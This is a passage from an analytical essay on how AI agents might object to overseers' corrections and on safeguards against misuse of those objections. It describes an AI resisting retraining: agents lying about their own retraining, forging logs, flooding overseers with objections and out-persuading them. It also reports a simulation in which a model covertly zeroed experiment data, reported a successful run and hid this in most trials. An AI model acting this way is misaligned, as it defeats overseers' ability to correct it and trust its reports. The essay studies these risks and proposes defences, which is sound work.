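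These agents were reporting their peers, not objecting to an overseer's correction. A score could still help a hospital decide which objections to read first, but it would need two changes. In the simulations, the system eventually ignores agents with very low scores. A hospital should still read their objections, after the others, because even an agent that habitually lies may notice a real danger. The score should also count for little when the agent has a large stake in the outcome. An agent with 100 confirmed reports and one failure still scores 96%, so it could earn trust on small matters and then use that trust to lie once about its own retraining.

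### When an argument becomes undue influence

An agent might get its way without lying because it argues much better than its overseer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy. The AI models changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

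The advantage seems to have come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

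The people in this study were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An operator who can check the agent's claims against a log is better able to resist persuasion. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up. But this fading offers little protection here, because an agent needs to persuade its overseer only until the overseer cancels the retraining.

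English contract law has a doctrine of *undue influence*, which can apply even if nobody has lied. In 2001, the House of Lords ruled that when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank should normally make sure that a solicitor has explained the risks to her without her husband present. She may still sign, and her husband may have given her good reasons to, but the meeting lets her weigh those reasons away from the person who benefits.

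An overseer can apply a similar test to an agent's argument. If the argument still convinces them after they have checked its claims and heard from someone with no stake in the matter, it is a good argument, however skilfully the agent put it. If it convinces them only while the agent is talking, or only because it makes more claims than anyone has had time to check, the influence is undue, even if the agent meant no harm.

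For retraining, the developer could limit the agent to one short written objection with a few claims, each linked to evidence, and have someone who has not talked to the agent decide. The agent could attach a longer file for engineers, because some faults take more than a paragraph to explain. The agent would still be persuasive under this limit, since even the restricted AI in the experiment matched some of the best debaters in the world. But the overseer would have fewer claims to check and more time for each. This procedure would be far too elaborate for a routine stop.

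### Safeguards that still let agents speak

Any rule that makes misuse harder can also discourage an honest agent from objecting. The safest rules remove what an agent gains from misuse without penalizing honest objections.

An agent could object to a stop order just to keep working while the objection is reviewed. A good way to prevent this is to require the agent to stop during the review. A false objection then gives it no extra working time, so nobody has to decide whether the objection was sincere. An honest agent can still object, though sometimes too late to prevent the harm it is warning about.

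Independent checking is the main defence against invention and exaggeration, but it works only if the agent cannot alter the evidence, for instance because it is kept in a log the agent cannot edit. To reduce one-sided reporting, the developer could require every objection to include the best fact in favour of the correction, and then check a sample for omissions. An agent might respond by mentioning only what it can prove, but it should also raise unproven concerns, just as a nurse should voice a worry without waiting for proof. The objection form should therefore have a section for these concerns, labelled as unproven.

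Limiting repeated objections stops an agent from flooding its overseer. The agent could be allowed to object once to each correction, and again only if it has new evidence. All copies of the agent would share this allowance. The overseer might never read the one permitted message, so an objection should count against the limit only after somebody has acknowledged it.

An agent that has run out of permitted objections may also resort to sabotage. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected twice to an experiment on an AI model, and the project's leader then restricted its right to post in the team's discussion. The agent secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a successful run. In 20 trials of the scenario, it interfered in 19 and hid what it had done in 11. Lynch and colleagues did not report a version without the restriction, so we can't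 tell whether the restriction contributed. Most of the other models never acted covertly. Still, a developer who closes a discussion should tell the agent who made the decision and where its objection is recorded, and should watch its actions closely for a while afterwards.

Penalties for bad faith need the most care, because an agent with a selfish motive, such as avoiding retraining, may still be telling the truth. Whistleblower laws in the European Union and Britain allow for the same possibility in people. The EU's 2019 directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true, even if they were wrong and whatever their motives. Member states must penalise only those who knowingly report falsehoods. Britain stopped requiring good faith for protection in 2013, but a tribunal may now cut a whistleblower's compensation by up to a quarter for acting in bad faith.

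This distinction is hard to reproduce in training because a developer can tell that an objection was wrong much more easily than whether the agent knew it was wrong. If the developer punishes every error, the agent will learn to stay silent. Suppose a correct objection earns 1 point and a mistaken one loses 9. The agent then gains by objecting only if it is more than 90% sure, but the hospital would want to hear about even a 10% chance of a fatal overdose.

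One remedy is to have the agent state how likely it thinks the harm is, and to penalise it by the square of the gap between that figure and what a reviewer later finds, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. If the agent believes there is a 10% chance of harm, reporting 10% gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. The agent always expects the lowest penalty from reporting the probability it believes, and the penalty for a 10% warning is only 0.01 if the reviewer finds no harm.

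This penalty for lying moves the agent away from cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats penalty-free lies and fully verifiable evidence as two ends of a range, with most real communication between them. But the penalty works only if reviewers can eventually find out what was true, and if the agent gives more weight to its score than to avoiding the correction. An agent that gives more weight to keeping its goal would accept a penalty of 0.25 to avoid retraining. If reviewers find that an agent has invented evidence, the developer should therefore lower its score, take it out of service and find out why it lied, because an agent that forges a log to protect its goal has shown that it needs the correction.
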